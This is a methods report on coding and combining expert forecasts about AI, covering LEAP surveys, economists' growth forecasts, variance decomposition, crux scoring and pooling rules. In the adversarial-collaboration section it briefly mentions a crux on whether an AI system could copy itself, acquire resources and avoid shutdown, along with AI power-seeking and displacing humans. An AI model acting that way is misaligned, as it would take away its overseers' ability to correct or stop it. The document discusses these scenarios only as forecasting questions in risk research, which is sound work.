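The fourth survey, in late 2025, asked about AI research and the companies behind it. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panellists attributed the building boom and the companies' high valuations to a bubble. Others expected better AI agents to raise revenue without much extra staff. Forecasters from both groups could give the same figure for 2030 but would probably revise it differently if AI companies' share prices fell.

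In the fifth survey, published in February 2026, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute's blog post described superforecasters as the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes this, quoting the institute's full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the quotations support its main point.

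Several superforecasters expected an early AI win because of how the test works. The human score to beat dates from 2024. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where access to data helps more than judgement. The institute also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. Someone who reasons this way can predict an AI win in 2028 without believing that AI will be the better forecaster. A coder who had only the blog post would probably enter "capability growth" as the driver, but one who had read the rationales would need to add "test design".

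The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth survey, which ran in May and June. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Panellists drew opposite conclusions from companies' voluntary restraint. Those who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one argued that governments have less need to act if companies hold back voluntarily. A coder would mark "voluntary restraint" for both groups, so the coder also needs to record whether each forecaster thinks it points to an earlier or later restriction.

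The tenth survey, in June and July 2026, asked about deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. The median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panellists in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* doubted that AI-discovered treatments will matter much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. Several thought AI might save lives by reducing poverty. These panellists disagree about how AI progress would lower deaths, so a coder should record the mechanism each one gives as well as the predicted effect.

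### Reasons behind economic forecasts

Karger and colleagues put their questions about the US economy to academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They analysed the rationales and also published examples for four outcomes: GDP growth, total factor productivity (growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain), labour force participation and wealth inequality. They chose the examples for each outcome as follows:

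1. They sorted the rationales by the forecast for 2030 into the top quarter, the middle half and the bottom quarter.
2. A language model scored each rationale on argument quality, clarity, comprehension and supporting evidence, criteria that human markers associate with good rationales.
3. They checked the high-scoring rationales with Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text, and dropped any that it classed as mostly AI-generated.
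4. They published the three highest-scoring rationales that remained in each group.

The 36 examples show the range of arguments but not how common each one is. For GDP growth, three examples came from each group, although the high group had 17 forecasts, the middle group 68 and the low group 14. The examples therefore cover about one in six of the high forecasts but only one in 23 of the middle ones. The researchers also note that a high score doesn't mean the forecast is more likely to be accurate.

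One economist in the high group forecast growth of 3.5% in 2030. A coder might record the rationale like this.

| Driver | Coding state | What the economist wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity trend without AI | Held fixed | Growth in productivity has slowed |
| Immigration | Held fixed | It has fallen, which lowers growth |
| AI progress by 2030 | Varied with numbers | Growth of about 2% if slow, 3% if moderate and 4% if rapid |
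| Speed of adoption | Held fixed | Firms need time to reorganise and deal with regulation |
| Research productivity | Varied | A large increase could raise growth if AI progress is rapid |
| Electricity supply | Absent | |

The word "electricity" does appear in the rationale, but only in a comparison with the decades that factories took to electrify.

Two other rationales show that coding forecasters as AI sceptics or optimists because their growth forecasts are low or high can misrepresent them. A superforecaster who predicted growth of only 1.8% expected AI to do little beyond the building of data centres, but mainly blamed corruption, weaker consumer confidence, lower immigration and less government support. Another superforecaster, in the high group at 3.84%, put the chance of human extinction at 40% if AGI arrives, so his pessimistic forecast for 2050 was growth of minus 100%.

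Some forecasters also wrote about how statisticians measure the economy. One economist expected official figures to understate productivity at first, because they poorly capture what firms spend on new ways of working, and to overstate it later, when that spending pays off. Measurement belongs in its own column because it could change the published figure without any change in how useful AI is.

### Drivers that recur

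The table lists drivers that forecasters raised in both projects and the outcomes they raised them for. An entry means that at least one published summary or rationale linked the driver to the outcome, so the table can't show which drivers were most common.

| Driver | Outcomes in LEAP | Outcomes in Karger and colleagues' survey |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI capabilities | Mathematics, speed of AI progress, impact on society | GDP growth, productivity, labour force participation |
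| Limits of existing AI designs | Mathematics, speed of AI progress | GDP growth |
| Slow adoption | Use of AI in science, self-driving taxis | GDP growth, productivity, labour force participation |
| Investment | AI's electricity use, data-centre capacity, mathematics | GDP growth, productivity |
| Energy | Speed of AI progress | GDP growth, productivity |
| Regulation | Sales of AI-discovered drugs, impact on society | GDP growth, productivity, labour force participation |
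| Physical bottlenecks | AI's electricity use, impact on society | GDP growth, productivity |

The same driver can raise forecasts of one outcome and lower forecasts of another. Regulation lowers forecasts of sales from AI-discovered drugs because approval takes years, but it raises some forecasts of labour force participation because governments may protect jobs. Adding up mentions of regulation across outcomes would therefore be of little use.

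Some reasons also fit more than one row. Forecasters who predicted low electricity use by AI wrote about chips, cooling water, transmission lines and permits. The first three are physical bottlenecks, but a permit is a regulatory decision that causes a physical delay. If one project's coder enters permits under regulation and another's enters them under bottlenecks, the two projects will appear to disagree even when their forecasters wrote the same thing.

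### From reasons to causes

Forecasters don't always know why they chose a number, and some choose it before they have a reason. In Karger and colleagues' survey, one superforecaster predicted that rapid AI progress would raise growth in 2030 but lower it in the long run. He called his numbers "just guesses" and wrote an addendum to explain why the direction changed, saying that rapid progress could do severe damage later. He may have believed this all along, or he may have come up with it afterwards to justify his numbers.

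A coder can sometimes test a reason against the numbers. The economist who forecast 3.5% growth explained that he had put "some weight" on rapid progress. If his overall forecast is roughly a weighted average of his three scenarios, rapid progress must have at least half the weight, even if slow progress has none:

0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 4% = 3.5%

The calculation suggests that rapid progress mattered more to his forecast than "some weight" implies. It doesn't prove a mistake, because his forecasts are medians, which don't have to average out like this. Another economist forecast labour force participation of 62% with slow AI progress, 64% with moderate progress and 61% with rapid progress. The reasons given, mainly immigration and demographic change, don't explain why participation would be highest with moderate progress.

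Conditional questions are a better test of how much a driver matters, because forecasters have to show how much it changes their answer. In the ninth LEAP survey, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion, or 52% more, if it is rapid. In the tenth, the AI progress scenario made little difference to forecasts of global life satisfaction in 2040, and most medians stayed at about 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10.

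Even these differences don't isolate the effect of AI capability. A world with rapid AI progress probably also has more investment and perhaps looser regulation, and a forecaster may take both into account. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that its scenarios partially identify the added risk from rapid progress. Asking about one driver at a time, such as a fixed supply of electricity, would better separate its effect from the others, but a survey that should take experts 30 to 40 minutes doesn't have room for many such questions.

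As another check, a coder could compare the reasons panellists give when a question is repeated. When LEAP repeated its question on AI's impact by 2040, 15% of panellists raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If a panellist named energy as the main obstacle in 2025, no longer mentioned it in 2026 and kept the same forecast, energy probably had little influence on the forecast.

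Long rationales also distort counts, because a coder who counts passages gives more weight to people who write more. The word totals in LEAP's first three surveys work out to roughly 2,300 words per superforecaster and 1,400 per expert. Counting each driver once per forecaster and question removes the repetition, but longer rationales can still include more drivers. Asking everyone to name their three most important reasons would make their influence more equal.

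The wording of a question and the background information and past figures that LEAP provides can also suggest reasons. For the question about AI in scientific research, these figures showed the use of AI roughly tripling between 2018 and 2022. Experts who forecast high use commonly extended that trend, though they might have thought of it without seeing the figures. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that shared background makes forecasts less independent. They have tested the effect of default answers and the order of options, and plan to experiment with the wording and order of questions. Withholding the background from a randomly chosen part of the panel would show how many of the reasons came from it.

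Omissions are harder to interpret. Many forecasters who gave AI a high chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. Those who gave a low chance generally didn't mention it. Some may not have heard of it, and others may have thought it not worth answering, as a few said openly. "Absent" is the right code for forecasters who didn't mention the statement, but it doesn't mean they overlooked it.

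Giving panellists a list of drivers would settle many of these cases, and the institute's eighth survey asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. But people may tick a factor they had not thought about until they saw it. Asking for reasons in free text before showing the list would let a coder separate the drivers forecasters raised themselves from those they only accepted. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* recommended an optional box for further thoughts at the end of each survey, which could capture drivers that don't belong to any one question.

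Interviews would reveal more about forecasters' reasoning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one panellist explains how he reached his answers on the Millennium Prize Problems and self-driving vehicles. The institute could interview a random sample of panellists soon after each survey and ask about the drivers they had left out and whether considering them would have changed their forecasts.

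## Finding where forecasters disagree

Two economists who forecast different growth rates may disagree about how fast AI will improve, how better AI will affect the economy, or both. Settling the argument requires knowing which, because tests of AI systems are relevant to the first question and data on companies' output are relevant to the second. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree over facts, theoretical models or values. They recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different levels of investment.

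### Whether it happens and what follows

A coder can separate the two disagreements if each forecaster has given three numbers: the probability of a condition (p), the outcome expected if it holds, and the outcome expected if it doesn't. These determine the forecaster's overall expectation:

expected outcome = p × outcome if it holds + (1 − p) × outcome if it doesn't

Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two invented forecasters of US economic growth in 2030. The standard deviations in brackets measure how unsure each forecaster is about growth within a scenario.

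| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 40% | 10% |
| Growth if progress is rapid | 8.0% (0.9) | 6.0% (0.9) |
| Growth otherwise | 2.0% (0.6) | 2.4% (0.6) |
| Overall expected growth | 4.40% | 2.76% |

A and B are 1.64 percentage points apart. To find out why, a coder can swap one input at a time. If B adopted A's 40% probability of rapid progress, B would expect growth of 3.84% and the gap would shrink to 0.56 points. If B kept its 10% probability but adopted A's two growth rates, B would expect 2.60% and the gap would widen to 1.80 points. A and B therefore disagree mainly about whether rapid progress will happen.

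Published forecasts often lack some of these numbers. In Cunningham's longer list, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), the main result for Korinek and Suh comes from a scenario in which AI automates all work within 20 years. A coder should enter their growth figure as an outcome under that condition and leave the probability empty. Acemoglu's forecast assumes far less automation, so comparing the two figures directly would mix disagreement about how much AI will automate with disagreement about how much growth that automation would produce.

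### Splitting the variance

Swapping numbers works for a pair of forecasters, but the results depend on who adopts whose numbers, and 69 economists make 2,346 pairs. Karger and colleagues instead divide up the variance of all the forecasts. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root.

They first combine the forecasters' ranges into one pooled distribution, then split its variance:

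total variance = variance between scenarios + variance within scenarios

For A and B, with equal weight, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Average the probabilities. The pooled chance of rapid progress is 25%.
2. Weight the forecasters within each scenario by how likely they think it is. A supplies 40/(40 + 10) = 80% of the pooled forecast for rapid progress, and 60/(60 + 90) = 40% of the pooled forecast for the alternative.
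3. Calculate the means. Growth averages 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.60% under rapid progress and 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24% otherwise. The overall mean is 0.25 × 7.60 + 0.75 × 2.24 = 3.58%.
4. Calculate the variance between scenarios: 0.25 × (7.60 − 3.58)² + 0.75 × (2.24 − 3.58)² = 5.39.
5. Calculate the part within scenarios that comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty: 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.
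6. Calculate the part within scenarios that comes from differences between A and B. This is 0.8 × 0.2 × (8.0 − 6.0)² = 0.64 under rapid progress and 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.4 − 2.0)² = 0.04 otherwise, for a weighted average of 0.19.

The total is 6.05, of which the variance between scenarios makes up 89%.

Most of the 89% comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur, which would remain even if both gave rapid progress the same probability. To isolate their disagreement, we keep the pooled growth rates of 7.60% and 2.24% and apply each forecaster's own probabilities to them. This gives expected growth of 4.38% for A and 2.78% for B, with a variance of 0.65. The other 4.74 is the forecasters' own uncertainty about the scenario.

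| | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Differences between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenario will occur | 4.74 (78%) | 0.65 (11%) |
| Growth within a scenario | 0.47 (8%) | 0.19 (3%) |

Only the right-hand column measures disagreement. About three-quarters of it concerns whether rapid progress will happen, which agrees with the swap.

### What the economists disagreed about

Karger and colleagues then applied the method to real forecasts. For each outcome, respondents gave a middle estimate and 10th and 90th percentile estimates, once overall and once assuming rapid progress. The researchers fitted a curve to each set of three numbers. They merged slow and moderate progress into one alternative and used the curves to work out what each forecaster must believe about it.

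For some respondents this was impossible. Suppose someone expects 2.5% growth overall, with a standard deviation of 1, but gives a 20% chance to rapid progress with 6% growth. Growth in the other scenario must then average about 1.6%, and the difference between the two scenarios alone implies a standard deviation of 1.75, above the stated 1. The researchers dropped such forecasts, which made up 11 to 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, according to the paper's main text. The appendix gives somewhat lower figures.

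The table shows how the variance in the remaining economists' forecasts divides, in percent.

| Outcome | Own uncertainty within scenarios | Differences within scenarios | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Differences about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 85.2 | 11.6 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
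| Labour force participation, 2050 | 56.7 | 39.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Top tenth's share of wealth, 2030 | 80.1 | 13.8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Top tenth's share of wealth, 2050 | 79.0 | 19.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Where they disagree with each other, it is almost entirely about what would happen within a scenario, not which scenario will occur. For growth in 2030, the ratio is more than 50 to 1. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree much more about the effects of capable AI than about its arrival. They present this as a challenge to Cunningham, who wrote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

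The economists' result is the reverse of the invented example mainly because they expect AI progress to make much less difference to growth. With two scenarios, the variance between them is

p × (1 − p) × (difference in mean growth)².

A and B have a pooled difference of 5.36 points, so this part of the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36² = 5.39. The economists gave rapid progress an average chance of 14%, and their results imply a difference of only about one point, so the same part is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12, or about 5% of a total variance of 2.23. Disagreement over whether a condition will hold has little effect on forecasts when everyone thinks the condition matters little.

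A rougher check, without fitted curves, supports the finding. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Median growth was 3.3% under rapid progress and 2.0% under slow progress, so moving that 13.3-point difference in probability from slow to rapid adds less than 0.2 percentage points to expected growth. The middle half of the economists' overall forecasts spans one percentage point, from 2.0% to 3.0%. The merged scenario hides a larger disagreement about slow versus moderate progress, but by the same reasoning, that disagreement accounts for only about 0.26 percentage points.

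LEAP's February 2026 survey repeated some of the questions from Karger and colleagues' survey. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance in LEAP's survey, compared with 10% in the earlier one, but the median forecast for overall growth in 2030 was 2.5% in both.

The scenarios are a weak point because each one bundled research, coding, robotics and other abilities. Two economists could both assume "rapid progress" but picture different AI abilities, and the decomposition would then count their disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. But these respondents could still have departed by different amounts.

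The researchers also capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions, to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating the variance. Some AI experts forecast well above that, with Cunningham listing forecasts of up to 30 percentage points of extra growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include people with the most extreme views on AI progress. Both conclusions could therefore be right about different people. The surveyed economists disagree with each other mostly about AI's effects, but their disagreement with someone who forecasts 30% growth may still be about AI progress itself.

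Disagreement made up 51% of the total in LEAP's first three surveys, according to Murphy and colleagues, compared with about 16% in the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Growth has a long statistical record that forecasters can start from, but many of LEAP's questions have no such record. For instance, the top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. LEAP's split also doesn't include scenarios, so it is unclear from the 51% whether the experts disagree about AI progress or about its effects.

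### Scoring a crux

When forecasters disagree about effects, researchers can decide what to investigate by looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would move the forecasters towards each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to score cruxes in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people with opposing views work together on their disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe two scores. The *value of information* measures how much one person should expect an answer to change their belief. The *value of discrimination* measures the expected change in the gap between two people's beliefs.

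Both scores require four probabilities from each person: those of the final outcome, the crux, the outcome if the crux happens, and the outcome if it doesn't. Any three determine the fourth, so a coder can calculate a missing one or check all four for mistakes.

In one of the report's illustrations, a worried person gives AI a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. The crux has a 20% chance of happening. If it does, the person's estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. One standard way to measure the information in the answer is entropy, which is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at certainty:

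H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The person starts with an entropy of 0.811 and expects to end with 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769. The crux therefore removes about 5% of the uncertainty. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it.

Measuring a crux's value as a percentage of the maximum allows comparison between people who start with very different estimates. A sceptic at 1% has an entropy of only 0.081. Consider a crux with a 20% chance of happening that would move the sceptic to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. On average, learning the outcome would remove about 9% of the sceptic's entropy, although the estimate would move by at most 2.4 percentage points.

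An answer can be informative to both people without bringing them closer on average. Suppose both illustrations describe the same crux. The two people now differ by 24 points. They would differ by 2.8 points if the crux happened and by 29.3 if it didn't, so the expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3, which is also 24. The expected gap always equals the existing gap if two people think a crux equally likely and the more worried one stays more worried either way.

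To narrow the gap in expectation, a crux generally has to be something the two people consider unequally likely. The following numbers are invented.

| | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crux happens | 60% | 10% |
| Risk if it happens | 30% | 5.5% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Overall risk | 25% | 1% |

The gap is 24 points now, and would be 24.5 if the crux happened and 17 if it didn't. The expected gap is 0.6 × 24.5 + 0.4 × 17 = 21.5 points using the worried person's probabilities, and 17.75 using the sceptic's. Each expects the evidence to move the other person. Someone calculating the score has to choose whose probability of the crux to use, or average the two, and should record the choice because it affects the result.

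### Sceptics and worried experts

The institute ran the collaboration over eight weeks in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants, so neither group represents experts in general.

The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and proposed cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant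 spent 31.

The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. But three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had given AI risk since the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap.

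One of the best short-term cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics who found theoretical arguments unpersuasive said a demonstration would make them more concerned. Concerned participants would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.48, about 5%.

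Few questions mattered much to both groups. The concerned group's highest-ranked cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its progress were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them. Both groups also rated the question of whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030 as highly informative. Such an answer shows whom a forecaster trusts but not what evidence would persuade those people, so a coder should treat it with care.

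The groups barely disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's median chance of catastrophe by its median chance of powerful AI gives the approximate chance of catastrophe once such AI exists. This is 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12% / 0.90) and 23% for the concerned group (20% / 0.88). By these rough estimates, almost all of the disagreement is about what follows from powerful AI.

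Part of that gap was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The sceptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

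These answers came from different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this might come from their position in the debate, because someone who predicts a break with history has to explain it, while a sceptic can point to past experience. A coder would need to see how a forecaster argues about other subjects before recording a preference for theory as a trait of that person.

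Even a well-scored crux depends on its wording. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong thought one criterion in the questions was much harder to meet than the others and would take a human team of engineers. Two participants who interpreted that criterion differently could give different probabilities while expecting the same events.

*The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* objects more broadly that readers can't use the cruxes to improve their own understanding of the world, though it rates the collaboration as the best of its kind at explaining disagreement. The objection is fair when applied to the scores. A 5% reduction in the gap shows that a question matters to the participants, but readers still need the participants' reasons to judge whether it should matter.

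### Later work

Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is a peer-reviewed account of the project, published in *Risk Analysis*. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public package of data and code, includes the participants' conditional forecasts under aliases, so other researchers can score the same cruxes by a different rule. The institute has also been exploring "counterpart credences", which measure how far one group's forecast would move if the other group were right about how likely a crux is. In the invented example above, the worried person's forecast would fall from 25% to an average of 18.75% if the sceptic were right that the crux has a 10% chance of happening.

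The small change in beliefs may be normal for such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) is based on a survey and interviews with 29 scholars who took part in 13 adversarial collaborations. When asked whether the work had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The most common outcome was a better understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. All 29 had completed a collaboration, so the figures leave out projects that broke down and may make the method look more successful than it is.

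### Questions nobody asked

A variance decomposition can separate disagreement only by the variables that researchers asked about. Karger and colleagues asked for growth forecasts under different rates of AI progress, but not under different rates of immigration or electricity supply. They report that economists explained their forecasts by citing falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Any disagreement about those drivers is included in the 16.1% attributed to differences within scenarios, along with disagreement about AI's effect on the economy.

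Asking about more conditions would separate some of the sources of disagreement, but the number of questions grows quickly. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations, and ten have 1,024. The 2023 participants gave forecasts for one crux at a time, but the cruxes are related. The institute acknowledges that an AI system that seeks power is more likely in a world where AI can write and deploy other AI. Adding up the separate answers therefore wouldn't show how much of the gap the cruxes together would close.

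More questions would still not reveal the importance of a driver that every forecaster holds fixed. For example, if they all assume that electricity supply will keep pace with demand, the questions would not reveal that a shortage would lower every forecast.

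## Combining coded forecasts, and when they are too different to combine

A government planning for AI may want a single figure from a coverage table, such as the chance that machines will be able to do every job by 2040. An analyst can get one by pooling, or combining several forecasts of the same target into one estimate. The arithmetic is simple, but different pooling rules give different answers from the same forecasts. Every rule will also produce a number even if the forecasts are of different events.

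### Pooling probabilities

Suppose three forecasters give an event chances of 5%, 20% and 80%, respectively. The *mean* is (5 + 20 + 80) / 3 = 35%. The *median* is the middle answer, 20%.

The *geometric mean of odds* takes more steps. An analyst turns each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n forecasters and turns the result back into a probability:

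odds = 0.0526, 0.25 and 4

pooled odds = (0.0526 × 0.25 × 4)^(1/3) = 0.375

pooled probability = 0.375 / (1 + 0.375) = 27%

The rules differ mainly in how they treat extreme answers. If the first forecaster says 0.5% instead of 5%, the mean falls only to 33.5% and the median stays at 20%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 15%. Adamczewski (2024) argues in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that this sensitivity is attractive only if extreme forecasts should be taken at face value, because they may come from overconfidence. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, unless another forecaster says 100%, in which case it is undefined.

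*Extremising* pushes a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one:

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^a

With a = 1.5, the 27% above becomes 19%.

The argument for extremising is that each forecaster may know something the others don't. If three people start at 50%, find unrelated pieces of evidence and each arrive at 70%, someone who had all the evidence should be at 93%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. The geometric mean of their odds stays at 70%, and an exponent of 3 would bring it to 93%. But if all three had read the same report, 70% would be right and the exponent should be 1. The best exponent therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which an analyst seldom knows.

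The forecasters' starting probabilities also matter, because the formula treats 50% as neutral. If three people began at 10% and independent evidence moved each of them to 20%, someone who had all three pieces of evidence should be at about 56%, yet extremising with a = 1.5 moves the pooled 20% down to 11%. This is a serious problem for AGI forecasts, because forecasters don't agree on a starting probability for something that has never happened.

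The evidence on which rule does best comes from other subjects. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) showed that averages of many people's probabilities match events better after extremising, which moves them closer to 0 or 1. Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of Epoch AI, recommended the geometric mean of odds in 2021, and it scored better than the plain mean on resolved Metaculus questions. Both tests needed questions with known answers, but Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no stock of resolved forecasts for calibration, so no rule has a track record there. An analyst can at least choose a rule before seeing the results and publish the mean and median together, since a large difference between them is a sign of lopsided opinion.

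### Pooling dates

A forecaster who sees a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045 has given two points on a curve. To pool several forecasts like this, an analyst has to draw a full curve through each forecaster's points. The analyst can then combine the probabilities that forecasters give for each year, or the years by which they reach each probability.

Adamczewski tried these options on the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers from October 2023. Each respondent to a timing question gave three points. AI Impacts had fitted a gamma distribution to them, a type of curve that can't always pass through all three, and some of the fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using curves that matched every answer exactly hardly changed the pooled result, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

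The choice of what to average mattered far more. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, respondents gave a median of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000. The mean was so high because answers in years have no upper limit and a few people gave enormous numbers. The geometric mean of odds failed too, because many respondents' curves reached 0% or 100%.

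That left the mean and the median of the probabilities. The pooled forecast reaches low probabilities later and high probabilities earlier with the median than with the mean, so it looks more certain. Adamczewski preferred the median for convenience, because it gives the same result whether you combine probabilities or years, but he rated his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low".

Neither rule works well when opinion is polarised. When asked for the chance that machines could do every occupation by 2100, one large cluster of respondents answered near 0% and another near 100%, so a pooled estimate of 50% would match almost none of their answers. Adamczewski therefore recommends publishing the range of the middle half of responses, and at least two points on the pooled curve instead of a single year.

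### Why meta-analysis misleads here

Medical researchers combine trials of a drug by *meta-analysis*, and a coverage table with a column of dates and a column of uncertainties looks ready for the same treatment. In the simplest version, each trial's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, which measures how far chance in the choice of patients may have moved the result:

weight = 1 / (standard error)²

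pooled estimate = sum of (weight × estimate) / sum of weights

Take two forecasts of AGI, one of 2030 with a standard deviation of 2 years and the other of 2050 with a standard deviation of 10. If an analyst uses the standard deviations as standard errors, the weights are 1/4 and 1/100, and the pooled date is

(0.25 × 2030 + 0.01 × 2050) / 0.26 = 2030.8.

The first forecaster gets 96% of the weight. The pooled estimate has a standard error of just under 2 years, which gives a 95% range of about 2027 to 2035. However, the second forecaster puts the chance of AGI by the end of that range at only about 6%.

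This weighting makes sense for trials because a small standard error usually means more patients took part, but a forecaster's range of dates is a statement of belief. The first forecaster may have better evidence or may be overconfident, and the formula gives the same weight in either case. If the forecaster narrowed the range from 2 years to 1 without learning anything, the weight would rise to 99%.

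Researchers also use meta-analysis to measure *heterogeneity*, the differences between results beyond what chance would produce. They first calculate Q, the weighted sum of squared distances from the pooled estimate. The I-squared statistic then compares Q with the value expected from chance alone, which is the number of studies (k) minus one:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or zero if this is negative.

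For the two forecasts, Q is 0.25 × 0.77² + 0.01 × 19.23² = 3.85, and I² is (3.85 − 1) / 3.85 = 74%. A reader would take 74% as a sign of substantial heterogeneity in a review of drug trials, but for forecasts I² depends heavily on how confident the forecasters claim to be, as the table shows for the same pair of dates.

| Standard deviations for 2030 and 2050 | Pooled date | I² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 10 years | 2030.8 | 74% |
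| 2 and 2 years | 2040 | 98% |
| 20 and 20 years | 2040 | 0% |

In the last row, two people's forecasts show no apparent heterogeneity even though their central dates are twenty years apart. I² also can't detect a difference in targets. If one forecaster meant AI that writes software and the other meant AI that does every job, but both said 2040, I² would be zero.

When trials differ, medical researchers often switch to a *random-effects* model, which assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial, as when a drug works better in one hospital than in another. The standard calculation estimates that variation and adds it to each study's variance. Applied to the two forecasts, it gives 2037.6, with a standard error of nearly 10 years. The result looks more sensible, but the assumption doesn't fit, because AGI under a single definition can arrive only once.

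Averaging the two forecasters' probabilities for each year avoids these assumptions. The pooled curve has a mean date of 2040 and a standard deviation of about 12 years, and its two humps show both opinions.

Survey medians are a partial exception because they have a sampling error. An analyst could weight two surveys by their standard errors, but the larger survey would then dominate, even though its extra respondents don't necessarily know more about the future. Adamczewski makes a related point about earlier charts of the AI Impacts results, which showed a narrow 95% interval around the average curve. That interval measures how precisely the survey estimated the average, whereas a band containing 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole chart.

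### Weights from judgement

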